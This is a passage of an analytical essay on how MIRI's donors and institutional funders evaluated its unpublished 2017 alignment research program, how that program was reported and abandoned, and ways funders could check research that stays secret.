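The policy's effect on donations is even harder to measure because Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $900,000 more in 2019 than in 2018, more than twice the drop in the fundraiser's total. Donors with no objection to secrecy might have seen this and decided that their money would do more good elsewhere. Isolating the policy's effect would require comparing MIRI with a similar charity that kept publishing and had many of the same donors, since tax law and cryptocurrency prices would have affected both.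 Donors' comments to MIRI make it fairly clear that the policy lost it some money, which could have been anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to several hundred thousand.

### A committee's average

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,112,500 for MIRI over two years, in addition to the last installment of its 2017 grant. It added $540,000 that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500. In February 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and calculated that the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant would together cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

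The accounts of the 2020 grant, MIRI's largest, don't quite match. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Open Philanthropy's main funders give, lists it as $6,243,750, which is $1,460,000 less than the full amount. MIRI at first credited the difference to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Holden Karnofsky (2019), who then led Open Philanthropy, had announced in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that Delo would provide around $5 million a year for Open Philanthropy to distribute. Delo then faced legal charges, and the partnership never went ahead. Open Philanthropy later stated that it had received nothing from him and that its main funders, the couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had supplied all the money for the affected grants, which include MIRI's.

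To decide the amounts, Open Philanthropy replaced the recommendation of a single program officer with a committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers. The committee covered its largest grantees in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the steps. The organizations submitted materials, and the members read them and met to discuss questions such as how much more money each organization could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the grantees, with the option of saving some of it for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these proposals to set the grants.

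Averaging gives enthusiasts a lot of influence. Suppose five members propose giving a charity $0, $1 million, $2 million, $2 million and $15 million. The average is $4 million, although four of the five wanted to give half that or less. A skeptic has less influence because nobody can propose a negative grant. Open Philanthropy chose averaging over majority voting to leave room for individual judgment. It didn't publish the votes on MIRI, so the $7.7 million could reflect broad confidence or the strong opinion of one or two people.

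Open Philanthropy gave almost no new reasons for its 2019 and 2020 grants. Both times, it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as in its past write-ups, and that the committee's aggregated judgments had set the amount. Those write-ups dated from 2016 and 2017, so the published assessment behind the largest grant in MIRI's history predated the nondisclosure policy.

It is not publicly known whether anyone on the committee read unpublished research. Open Philanthropy didn't name the members, release what MIRI had submitted, or mention confidential work when it described the procedure. MIRI may have included some in its submission. But the committee's task was to compare several organizations and divide a budget among them, which its members could do without reading any mathematics.

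Open Philanthropy said it found it particularly hard to understand each grantee well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. It also said it believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. It had published both statements by September 2019, five months before the $7.7 million grant. A donor who took the size of that grant as a sign that somebody had checked the secret research was making the mistake Open Philanthropy had described.

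### The smaller institutional funders

The Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers distribute other people's donations, gave fuller reasons. In early 2019 the managers chose grants by a mix of independent votes and discussion. In the fund's report *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka, a manager who also worked on LessWrong, explained why they gave MIRI $50,000. Logical induction had surprised him. He wasn't sure how useful it would be, but he took it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could in principle make progress, which he had doubted. He also considered the staff exceptionally competent and mentioned the engineers MIRI had hired from good startups.

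Habryka put a lot of weight on character. MIRI's core staff had worked on alignment when it brought them neither money nor status, which he saw as a strong sign of integrity. He concluded that if they did something weird and he couldn't understand why, they would often still be right. He didn't discuss the nondisclosure policy, but his argument would apply to it. I find the argument only partly convincing, because working for years on an unpopular problem shows that people don't simply follow incentives, but people who are stubbornly wrong do this too.

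Habryka kept the grant small because MIRI already had enough money, but he wasn't comfortable with this reasoning. If a few organizations do vastly more good than the rest, and the staff, outlook and choice of problem that make them good change little as they grow, a funder should keep giving to the one it thinks is best long after the obvious needs are met. But the funder may guess wrong, and too much money can make an organization hire too fast. Habryka remained confused about how much another dollar for MIRI was worth.

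A year later the fund gave MIRI $100,000. Helen Toner, another fund manager, wrote that MIRI was challenging to evaluate because much of its work was not public, and much of what was public fitted no existing discipline (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). She still thought there was enough evidence that it was doing good work, citing the team's track record, the quality of some recent recruits, and above all a decision theory paper that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted.

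One reader objected that a single accepted paper was an extremely low bar for a whole institute, since many doctoral students do better on their own. Another replied that the journal accepted only about 5% of submissions and had come fourth in a poll ranking philosophy journals. The first reader conceded that getting in was harder than they had thought, but still didn't consider it a significant point in MIRI's favor given the organization's size. A bigger problem was that the paper came from MIRI's older, public research. MIRI had presented *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, at a workshop in 2017. Its acceptance showed that this earlier research could satisfy good philosophers, but it was a poor guide to the 2017 program.

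The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its figures without giving reasons. It runs a joint process for its own money and that of two donors, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. According to the fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), six recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization, and the donors decide how much weight to give each recommender. A spreadsheet then simulates many ways of dividing the money, and the donors can adjust the result. The process favors organizations that at least one recommender is excited about, and the fund warned that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

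MIRI received $340,000 in the first round of 2020, including $280,000 from Tallinn. He gave another $543,000 in the second round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020), though MIRI reported $563,000. In that round he gave more to CHAI ($779,000), which published its research and had a much smaller budget. Over nine tenths of MIRI's money from the two rounds therefore came from Tallinn, who had already supported MIRI, although the table above credits a fund.

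The Survival and Flourishing Fund named four of its recommenders in the first round and two in the second, and the others stayed anonymous. Andrew Critch, one of those named, had worked at MIRI, so he presumably knew its people well. But neither this fund nor the Long-Term Future Fund reported that anyone had read MIRI's unpublished research. Both may have relied on private conversations, but the only evidence they gave publicly about the 2017 program was the quality of the people working on it.

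### The case for giving on trust

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defended grants that look poorly justified to outsiders. He compared a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. The two are equally good on average, so a funder who wants to do as much good as possible has no reason to prefer the safe one. If the second could prevent 10,000 deaths, it would be twice as good on average, even though it would probably fail.

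Karnofsky thought some of the greatest successes in philanthropy had begun as gambles like these. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that greatly increased harvests in poor countries and that many people believe saved over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was, by one historian's account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. One success of this size could make up for a great many failures. Karnofsky acknowledged that people remember the successes and forget the failures, but he didn't think there had been enough comparable philanthropists for this to explain his examples.

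Karnofsky concluded that a funder who wants enormous successes should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because others have usually funded ideas with that support already. He also thought the funder should not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, since its staff would then avoid anything hard to explain. He wanted it to rely on people who understand a subject deeply and to back strong leaders with few conditions. He accepted that this would sometimes mean funding friends, and that outsiders would often see a small circle of people reinforcing each other's opinions. He thought a funder who always avoided this would miss some of its best opportunities.

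Much of this fits MIRI, which had an unusual approach that few experts appreciated and leaders its funders respected. But in Karnofsky's ideal grant, a trusted staff member knows the subject deeply, is very excited about the work, and has good answers when a colleague asks how it might fail. The anonymous reviewer of logical induction played a similar role in 2017, but Open Philanthropy never mentioned anyone doing so for MIRI's private research. Without such a person, the funder is betting on the researchers alone. That can still be reasonable, but Karnofsky's argument supports it less.

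Karnofsky also promised that Open Philanthropy would tell readers the main pros and cons of a decision, the premises it depended on, the process, and what they could do to reach a confident opinion of their own. For the 2020 grant, Open Philanthropy described the process and referred readers to its old lists of pros and cons, but it could not tell them how to reach a confident opinion about research they weren't allowed to read. Karnofsky had warned that the write-ups would not always be enough for people who didn't already trust Open Philanthropy, so his essay gave small donors little reason to copy its grants.

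This strategy is also very hard to test. The post *How many hits does hits based giving get* calls the approach plausible and proposes a study of how often it works. Suppose a funder says a tenth of its grants will succeed, and its first 20 all fail. If the funder is right about its odds, this will happen about 12% of the time. It would take 29 failures in a row for the chance to drop below 5%. A single failed grant, however large, is almost no evidence of whether the funder chooses well.

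### Funders who trust each other

Ben Hoffman objected to this way of giving in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017). He compared effective altruism's funders to a three-year-old girl who earned stickers for good behavior and one morning covered the whole chart with them herself. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, measured its own impact by website visits and by how much people gave on its advice. As far as he knew, it had not checked whether the benefits it predicted had occurred. It then used its reputation to ask for trust in more speculative causes, where results were harder to check.

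In Hoffman's summary, donors who had once heard a direct argument for a particular charity now heard that they "ought to trust the people we trust". He compared this to a confidence game, though he didn't accuse anyone of fraud. He thought some confidence games do no harm, but argued that bad projects benefit most from them. He noted that when someone has achieved a lot, a small visible part usually suggests a large amount of solid work underneath, but anybody can produce the visible part and claim the rest. He wanted funders to wait for audited results before investing more. He admitted that this would slow down good projects, but he expected most of the money to go to worthless ones otherwise.

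He wasn't criticizing MIRI, and he even cited Yudkowsky as someone who had persuaded people by writing at length about how to reason, without trying to control what they did in the meantime. But the grants to MIRI show some of the pattern he feared. One of Habryka's reasons for trusting MIRI in 2019 was that Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and other funders supported it. In 2020 Habryka was a recommender in both of the rounds that guided Tallinn's gifts. Tallinn's confidence in MIRI had thus helped to form an opinion that may in turn have influenced Tallinn, though Habryka's ratings aren't public and his influence could have been small. The Long-Term Future Fund, which also funded MIRI, planned to have MIRI's researchers assess the quality of independent deconfusion research that it paid three people to do in 2019.

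Support from several funders is stronger evidence that a group is productive if each funder looked into the group independently. Suppose that a donor thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a group is productive, and that a funder who looks into it is twice as likely to support a productive group as an unproductive one. If four funders look independently and all support the group, its chance of being productive rises to 89%. If one funder looks and the other three follow it, the chance rises only to 50%, even though the donor still sees four endorsements.

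MIRI's funders were somewhere between these extremes. Habryka gave several reasons, and support from others was only one of them. The funders also didn't simply match each other's enthusiasm. In 2020, for example, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gave MIRI $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected. Still, each funder that explained its reasons relied mostly on MIRI's people and published record, so their endorsements were partly based on the same evidence.

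Hoffman also quoted Open Philanthropy's warning, made when it funded OpenAI, that supplying a large share of an organization's money might force it to choose between giving poor guidance and leaving the organization with "essentially no accountability". By 2020 Open Philanthropy was in that position with MIRI. The committee was partly an attempt to deal with this problem by having several people question each organization instead of one person. But if none of them had read the research, the extra people would not have made the questions about it much better.

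Hoffman's remedy would have been too strict for a group like MIRI. Theoretical research can go for years without a result that anyone could audit, and a funder who insisted on one would never pay for the slow early work. A milder rule would be to keep support steady until there is something to examine. Open Philanthropy instead tripled its yearly support between 2018 and 2020. The hope of an enormous success can justify continuing to fund research that is unlikely to succeed, but a funder who triples its support should have some reason to think that success has become more likely or that the extra money will buy much more progress. Open Philanthropy may have had such a reason, but the main change that outsiders could see was that MIRI had hired more people.

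## What MIRI reported about its progress, from 2018 to 2026

Donors who could not read the 2017 program's research could still read MIRI's reports on its progress. At first MIRI was very hopeful. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares recalled that at the start nobody had known whether Fallenstein's intuitions would work out. Since then, he wrote, each line of inquiry had led to new ones, and "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped it might eventually open a way to attack every basic problem in aligning an AI built for limited tasks.

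MIRI next reported on the program in *2018 in Review* (May 2019). It described progress in 2018 as "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations", but significantly slower than it would have liked. MIRI attributed the slowness partly to the usual difficulties of writing software.

That December, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that progress had been slower than he *expected*, which was worse news. He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks. But he felt that progress was steady, and he expected exciting results on the central problems of alignment "reasonably soon". He added that years often pass between sizable results in this kind of research.

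In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, saying that MIRI had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling the work back.

### Feeling less confused

In 2019, Soares's evidence of progress was mostly how the work felt to him. He said that each week he was less confused than the week before. He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at the difficulty for hours, realize they had been thinking about something the wrong way, and come away with a much better idea of what was going on.

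It is natural to report this when the product is deconfusion, and in other subjects an outsider can check such a report. Soares's example in 2018 was infinity. As a ten-year-old he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, because subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 equals 0. By 20 he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and could think about the subject coherently. Anyone can test whether a student has got past this confusion by asking what is wrong with the subtraction. Nobody outside MIRI could ask Soares a similar question, because he did not say what he had been confused about.

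He did describe the sort of thing that made him feel he was making progress. The researchers might notice that the right tool for thinking about three problems that had looked quite different was order theory, the mathematics of ranking things, including cases where some pairs cannot be compared. Separate pieces of their frameworks would then turn out to be the same, making the whole simpler.

Mathematicians are right to get excited when one idea unexpectedly fits several problems, since this often means they have found something real. But order theory is so general that it fits many things, sometimes trivially. Soares didn't name the three problems, so readers can't tell whether the fit was meaningful or trivial. He also added "or something along those lines", so it is unclear whether he was describing an actual discovery.

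MIRI also wrote in 2018 that it had long-term ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress. It admitted that outsiders would have to rely mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. It didn't publish a list of these feats, and a year later readers could not tell whether its researchers had achieved any.

The feeling of progress should have counted for little, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that at the end of 2018 a reader gave the program a 50% chance of being sound. Researchers in a sound program might report feeling steadily less confused 90% of the time, and those in a doomed one 80% of the time, because even a bad theory becomes easier to work with through practice. Such a report raises the chance only to 53%. Suppose also that in any year a sound program has a 60% chance of producing a result that excites its own researchers,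 and a doomed one 10%. If the year passes without such a result, the chance falls from 53% to 33%.

In December 2019, Soares reported that the research felt as if it was going well, but that the exciting results he had expected had not arrived. A year before MIRI gave up on the program, a reader could have concluded from these numbers that it would probably fail.

### Why MIRI stopped

The main reason Soares gave was speed. He thought that if a project was moving too slowly to be ready before somebody built AGI, researchers would do better to drop it and look for one with a real chance. This reason can apply even to sound research, such as a program that needs 30 years when the researchers expect to have ten.

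Soares was uncertain whether the deeper cause was poor execution by MIRI, a problem that was too hard, or a flaw in the underlying theory. If MIRI's execution was at fault, a better team could use the same ideas. If the problem was too hard, the ideas may still be good, but a new team should expect to need much more time or many more people. If the theory was flawed, nobody should try again without changing it.

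Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. They thought somebody might rescue the projects by finding mistakes in how MIRI had approached them. But attempting this would leave less time to look for a better plan.

The program's leaders lost hope in it, although it had not failed any test that MIRI had announced beforehand. Outsiders could not check whether the leaders were right to lose hope, and they had not been able to check the earlier feeling of progress either.

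The pandemic may have hastened MIRI's decision to shift away from its 2017 program. In 2020 many of its researchers moved to fairly rural areas, where they lived and worked together in small groups. MIRI reported that they got feedback faster there, ran more experiments that could settle an important question, and changed direction more often. It called the shift away from the 2017 program the biggest of these changes. If that is right, MIRI might have reached the same conclusion earlier with a different way of working, though another year of slow progress might have led it there anyway.

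Some staff left MIRI because its new direction didn't suit their skills. Others tried to rescue parts of the program or turned to different experiments. MIRI didn't say who was in which group. Shlegeris, who had worked on the undisclosed research, has been at Redwood Research, another alignment organization, since mid-2021, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. Hubinger, whose research was public, stayed until January 2023 and then joined the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he had nothing in particular against MIRI.

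MIRI said in its 2024 strategy update that it had continued to support the 2017 program's research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. A MIRI staff member explained on LessWrong that MIRI put everything it had into a direction only if it saw significant hope in it, but would still fund one that had "a tiny scrap of hope". The program no longer met the higher standard, though it might still meet the lower one.

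### The reports as forecasts

MIRI also made forecasts that a donor could check.

| Forecast | When MIRI made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spending of about $2.8 million in 2018 | Late 2017 | Just over $3.75 million (MIRI's first estimate was $3.5 million) |
| Spending of $4.4–5.5 million in 2019 | Late 2018 | About $6 million |
| 6–8 new research staff by the end of 2019 | May 2019 | 8 |
| Spending of $6.4–7.4 million in 2020 | December 2019 | Slightly above $7.4 million |
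| About ten more research staff by the end of 2021 | December 2019 | MIRI scaled back its largest program in 2020, and some staff left |
| Exciting research results "reasonably soon" | December 2019 | The program had "largely failed" a year later |

Each year MIRI spent more than it had forecast, partly because it had received extra money and found uses for it, but its spending forecasts became more accurate. Its May 2019 hiring forecast was correct. Its research forecast mattered most to donors, but it was the only one without a number or a date. "Reasonably soon" is too vague to be strictly wrong, but anyone who took the phrase in its ordinary sense and donated because of it turned out to be badly mistaken.

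Soares doesn't seem to have misled anyone deliberately. He was franker about MIRI's main program than most charities are about theirs. He admitted his disappointment in the middle of a fundraiser, and in 2020 he wrote that the project had largely failed, when he could have talked about a change of emphasis instead.

In its 2019 report, MIRI wrote that it remained optimistic that it could make faster progress with more staff time. This claim bore directly on the case for donating, and it was the least reliable part of the report. MIRI's leaders gave up in 2020, when its team was at its largest. This doesn't prove that the extra staff achieved nothing, since new people take time to become useful. But MIRI had told donors in 2018 that the new research would benefit much more from extra people than its mathematical work had, and nothing it reported afterwards supports this.

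Readers could have noticed that MIRI's wording changed during 2019. MIRI wrote in May that the program was meeting the organization's high expectations, and in December that it was falling short of them. Both reports used the word "steady", which made them sound more alike than they were.

They had also lost a series of scores that would have helped. Garrabrant had forecast MIRI's public progress for 2018 in five areas, on the usual scale from 1 to 5. Two areas matched his forecast and three fell short: decision theory scored a 2 instead of a 3, robust delegation a 1 instead of a 2, and embedded world-models a 1 instead of a 3. Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can represent a larger world that contains it. Garrabrant could have given that area a 2 for a result MIRI wrote up in 2018, but he credited the result to 2017 because his colleagues had found it then.

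The scoring was scrupulous, but MIRI warned that the scores no longer indicated much about its overall progress, because more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI made no new forecasts for 2019 because it couldn't predict what it would disclose. It seems never to have published ratings for the private research, although a rating between 1 and 5 would have revealed almost nothing about the content.

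Donors were also unlikely to get a second opinion from inside MIRI. One researcher MIRI used to pay later wrote that it feels unnerving to criticize the people who write your paycheck, even though MIRI had never pressured the researcher to keep quiet.

### The missing tiling paper

MIRI did announce one definite result from this period. While working mainly on the new research, Soares had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling agents problem. MIRI promised a paper on it and in May 2019 still called the paper forthcoming, but it seems never to have appeared.

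In 2025, James Payor, whom MIRI had hired in 2018, published a post called *Working through a small tiling result*, which contains a simple version of the problem. Somebody either offers a computer program some chocolate, or shows it the code of another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program and every later successor to take the chocolate.

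The obvious design is a program that takes the chocolate and accepts any successor that it can prove to be good, where a good program is one that takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. Surprisingly, this program cannot accept an exact copy of itself. To do that, it would have to prove that everything it accepts is good. In other words, it would have to prove the following for every program *Y*:

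If there is a proof that *Y* is good, then *Y* is good.

Although this looks obvious, the program cannot soundly prove it. Suppose *Y* refuses chocolate. Then *Y* is not good, so the statement is true only if the program's logic cannot prove that *Y* is good. By proving the statement, the program would show that its logic cannot prove this falsehood. That would also show that its logic is free of contradictions, since a contradictory logic proves everything. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that only a contradictory logic can prove itself free of contradictions. The program therefore has no sound way to trust its own copy.

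Payor avoids this problem by changing the definition of "good". A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the same sense. Since the program accepts only successors for which it has found such a proof, it meets the second condition automatically, and it can accept its copy. Payor called the solution brittle. The program still rejects some successors that look safe, such as one that checks only for a proof that a proof exists. He also noted that somebody had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

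He asked readers for references to related work and did not mention a solution by Soares. If Soares had found a general solution, a former colleague interested in the same problem might well have heard of it, but might also have had to keep it secret. Other people have continued to work on the problem from the beginning. Demski's *Understanding Trust* sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. The two posts by Soares in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* collection date from 2013 and 2015.

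Soares had already decided to publish the paper, so it probably wasn't withheld as dangerous. He had also said that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers, so he may never have got round to it. But outsiders couldn't have told whether that was the reason or he had found a mistake in the proof. Donors who counted the solution as evidence for the new research had relied on a result that nobody outside MIRI could confirm.

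In 2018, MIRI did publish a related result from its agent foundations research. Sam Eisenstat, one of its researchers, solved a version of the tiling problem for agents that are uncertain about logic.

### What other researchers lost

MIRI seems never to have published a technical account of what it tried in the 2017 program or where the program went wrong, so outsiders have had to guess. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it sounded as if people at or close to MIRI had tried many times to build AGI themselves, or to find the knowledge needed for it, and had become pessimistic because they failed. MIRI had described something much more modest, but in too little detail for other people to easily correct the guess.

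People with a similar idea probably lose the most, because they can't find out whether MIRI tried it or which of Soares's three explanations applies. The small team described in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* had this kind of difficulty with an older approach. Some of its work in 2022 and 2023 involved symbolic reasoning, in which a program follows explicit logical rules. The team even wrote a modern solver for logical formulas from scratch. Kwa had the impression that most earlier attempts to build AI this way had failed, but he still had no good idea why.

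Shlegeris, who by then had left MIRI but knew its private research from the inside, told the team that its ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists for it to expect easy discoveries. Kwa also said he would have left the project earlier if he had heard Shlegeris's criticisms sooner. People who have never met a former employee can't get this kind of advice, but a written account of the failure would have given some of it to everybody.

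It is reasonable to think that nobody lost much by not having a long report from MIRI. Kwa's team abandoned several directions after deciding that they were intractable or irrelevant, and he felt that the team had learned very little from doing so. If MIRI's researchers had similar experiences, a long report might have consisted mostly of ideas that looked promising for only a few months. Soares could not say why the program had failed, so the report might also have reached no conclusion. A group that thinks it is running out of time also has more important work to do than writing up old research.

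Deciding what to include would also have been awkward. Kwa's team could share its own ideas but needed Soares's permission to share his. Before telling anyone about an insight, the members would have needed a long conversation about which earlier ideas it came from, and this discouraged them from sharing anything. Researchers who had worked together for three years under MIRI's rules would have had even more trouble separating the ideas that were safe to share from the rest.

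These are good reasons not to write a complete history, but MIRI could still write a few pages. Even a list of the approaches it tried, with a sentence on why it dropped each one, could save another researcher months. Kwa eventually published a frank account of his own failed project, including its methods and mistakes, because after a year without impressive results he was less worried about sharing most of it. Another member of the team disagreed with his gloomy tone and said the experience had been strongly positive. Readers have no comparable account of the much larger program that ended in 2020.

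MIRI's staff took whatever they learned to their next jobs. Payor (2026) is designing a programming language in which a computer can check that software does what its author intended. The 2017 program also relied on Haskell and type theory, so some of his experience there may well be useful. But he doesn't mention the program, and an outsider working on the same problem cannot learn from it.

### Donors who regretted their gifts

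A donor who had reportedly given MIRI more than $100,000 was not satisfied with its frankness, and complained on LessWrong that Yudkowsky had no workable plan for alignment. The donor thought MIRI should have changed its views radically as AI developed, and that it had not done so because it would have lost its funding.

Another reader thought the donor could be sad and angry even if MIRI had done nothing wrong. No researcher can promise that one more donation will make a large difference, and MIRI had made no such promise. But this reader believed, based on a 2023 interview, that Yudkowsky had realized in 2015 that he had no workable plan and did not share this until 2022, so the donor had given money without knowing something important. A third reader disagreed because, as far as they knew, Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a workable plan and so had not hidden the lack of one.

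The third reader's point is a good answer to the charge of concealment, but it doesn't fully answer the donor. People gave to MIRI because they hoped it would find a plan, so they needed to know how much hope its leaders had left. MIRI told them this about the 2017 program in December 2020, but nobody outside MIRI knows how many months earlier Soares and Yudkowsky had begun to lose hope. It is also unclear when this donor gave, so the gift may have had nothing to do with the program.

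### From research to persuasion

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, talking with other researchers and writing up its general views. In 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It wrote that nobody, including MIRI itself, had made much progress compared with what was needed. When it polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

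MIRI had also become a little more hopeful about persuasion. The public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week. MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought research was its greater strength in the longer term. She wanted MIRI to do more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and to aim its arguments at government advisers and decision-makers in AI companies.

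The new work is much easier for donors to see. They can read a draft treaty or a popular book without knowing any mathematics, and decide for themselves whether the arguments are good. They still can't easily tell whether the work has made a treaty more likely.

At the end of 2024, MIRI wrote in a post that it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund policy and communications. It had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, so it held no formal fundraiser, but it invited donations and asked people what they thought. One reader replied that the post contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of the communications team agreed, and said that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and preparing, and that donors could reasonably wait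 until it made a proper request for money the following year.

### The 2025 fundraiser

MIRI made that request in December 2025, in its first fundraiser since 2019. It wanted $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and have $10 million left.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budget over the last several years. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader wanted MIRI to describe the others and give basic facts about each dangerous one, such as the hours worked, the type of project, whether it was still running, and its effects.

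Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that the lists were missing mainly because MIRI was seeking money only from donors who are happy with something like hits-based giving, not because of secrecy. He thought donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI, which had never been that predictable and did not intend to be. MIRI wanted to be free to try strange things without justifying each one exhaustively. It did publish some lists of outputs and some budgets in some years.

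The reader wasn't satisfied and asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI knew, which failures had been reasonable risks, what each had cost, and what the past suggested about the future. The reader pointed out that other charities also change their projects often and have to answer such questions when they ask for money.

Sabien then gave his personal opinion of MIRI's record. He considered agent foundations a clear success, along with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He thought a large research effort "of 2020/2021" had been absolutely the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". This sounds like the 2017 program, but MIRI announced in December 2020 that it was scaling that program back. Sabien may have misremembered the dates, or he may have meant a later attempt that outsiders know nothing about. A list of projects with dates would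 have settled the question.

His reply was honest and didn't try to win over donors who would be unhappy with MIRI, but dividing donors into two kinds doesn't excuse the missing facts. Donors who fund gambles don't need a guarantee that any will succeed, but they do need some idea of how often past gambles succeeded and how much they cost. MIRI spent about $17 million from 2018 to 2020 and called the 2017 program its largest focus in those years. It seems never to have said how much of the money went to the program, so outsiders don't know how much this failed bet cost.

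Outsiders also can't judge whether it was the right bet. That depends on the odds in 2018, when Soares had written only that MIRI's approach had "a shot". Sabien said that people at MIRI seem to be pretty well calibrated about their projects' chances, meaning that about a fifth of the projects they give a 20% chance succeed. This would be useful to a donor willing to take risks, but he gave no figures. He also said that he couldn't use past projects to help an outsider evaluate the next ones, because MIRI was planning things it had never tried.

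Sabien had said that danger was not the reason for the missing lists, so donors no longer had to wonder whether MIRI was withholding them for safety. MIRI had chosen to spend its time on other things, although it could have published the number of people on a project, its dates and its cost without describing any ideas.

Other commenters argued about whether MIRI's old predictions should count against it. One recalled that Yudkowsky had favored symbolic AI over deep learning as late as 2015 or 2016, and complained that he had never explained why he changed his mind. In January 2026 the same commenter looked up the old Facebook exchanges and wrote that they had misremembered some important details. Sabien answered that Yudkowsky had never been confident about which kind of AI would become powerful first. Sabien thought that which kind came first hardly mattered to the outcome, unless only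 one kind could be aligned reliably. In its 2017 program, MIRI tried to build the foundations for a system that could be. If Sabien is right about what matters, donors could have learned much more from an account of why that program failed than from anything Yudkowsky once wrote about deep learning.

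## Ways to check research that stays unpublished

A funder who can't read a group's research may still want to know whether the researchers did the work, whether the work was good, and whether they had a sound reason to keep it secret. The answers can differ. Nobody seems to doubt that MIRI's engineers worked hard on the 2017 program, but MIRI concluded that the results fell short, and outsiders still don't know whether any of them were dangerous.

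In 2025, a reader asked MIRI for basic facts such as the hours spent on each withheld project. Those facts would mostly show that somebody did the work, and a funder can learn more from other methods.

| Method | Did they do the work? | Was it good? | Did it have to be secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted reviewer reads it | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer is competent | Yes, if the funder asks for an opinion on this |
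| The group seals a dated document and opens it later | Partly | Only after the group opens it | No |
| The group releases everything after a fixed delay | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | Usually, but late |
| Funders pay only for finished results | Yes | Yes | No |

### Choosing a trusted reviewer

A trusted reviewer is an outsider who reads unpublished work in confidence and tells others whether it is good. Larks suggested that MIRI's large donors might do this for its small ones. Using a trusted reviewer is the only method in the table that can answer all three questions while the work is still secret, but a lot depends on who chooses the reviewer.

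Suppose a competent reviewer would approve of 80% of productive groups and 30% of unproductive ones. If a funder starts from even odds and picks the reviewer, a favorable review raises the chance that the group is productive to 73%. But suppose the group quietly asks five people and mentions only one who liked its work. An unproductive group then has an 83% chance of finding such a person, and a productive one is almost certain to. A favorable review now raises the chance that the group is productive to only 55%.

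The group can't leave the choice entirely to the funder either, because it has to trust the reviewer with its secrets. As a reasonable compromise, the group could list about ten people it would trust, and the funder could pick two of them and announce the choice before they start. MIRI might have struggled to write that list. In 2016, one outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world could immediately begin a project like the one the reviewer was reading about. Some of the best judges also worked at the companies whose progress worried MIRI.

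The funder and the group also have to agree on what the reviewer may say. A verdict without reasons reveals very little about the research, but readers can't tell from it how carefully the reviewer thought. Detailed reasons are more convincing but also more likely to reveal something the group wants to keep private. Whatever they agree on, the reviewer needs the right to publish a bad verdict, because otherwise the group could block bad reviews and allow only good ones.

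Each reviewer is one more person who might leak the research. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) calculates this risk. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it falls to 4%. Adding two reviewers in the 99% case lowers the chance from 74% to about 72%, so a group of that size is much more likely to have a leak from its own staff than from the reviewers.

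### Conjecture's three levels

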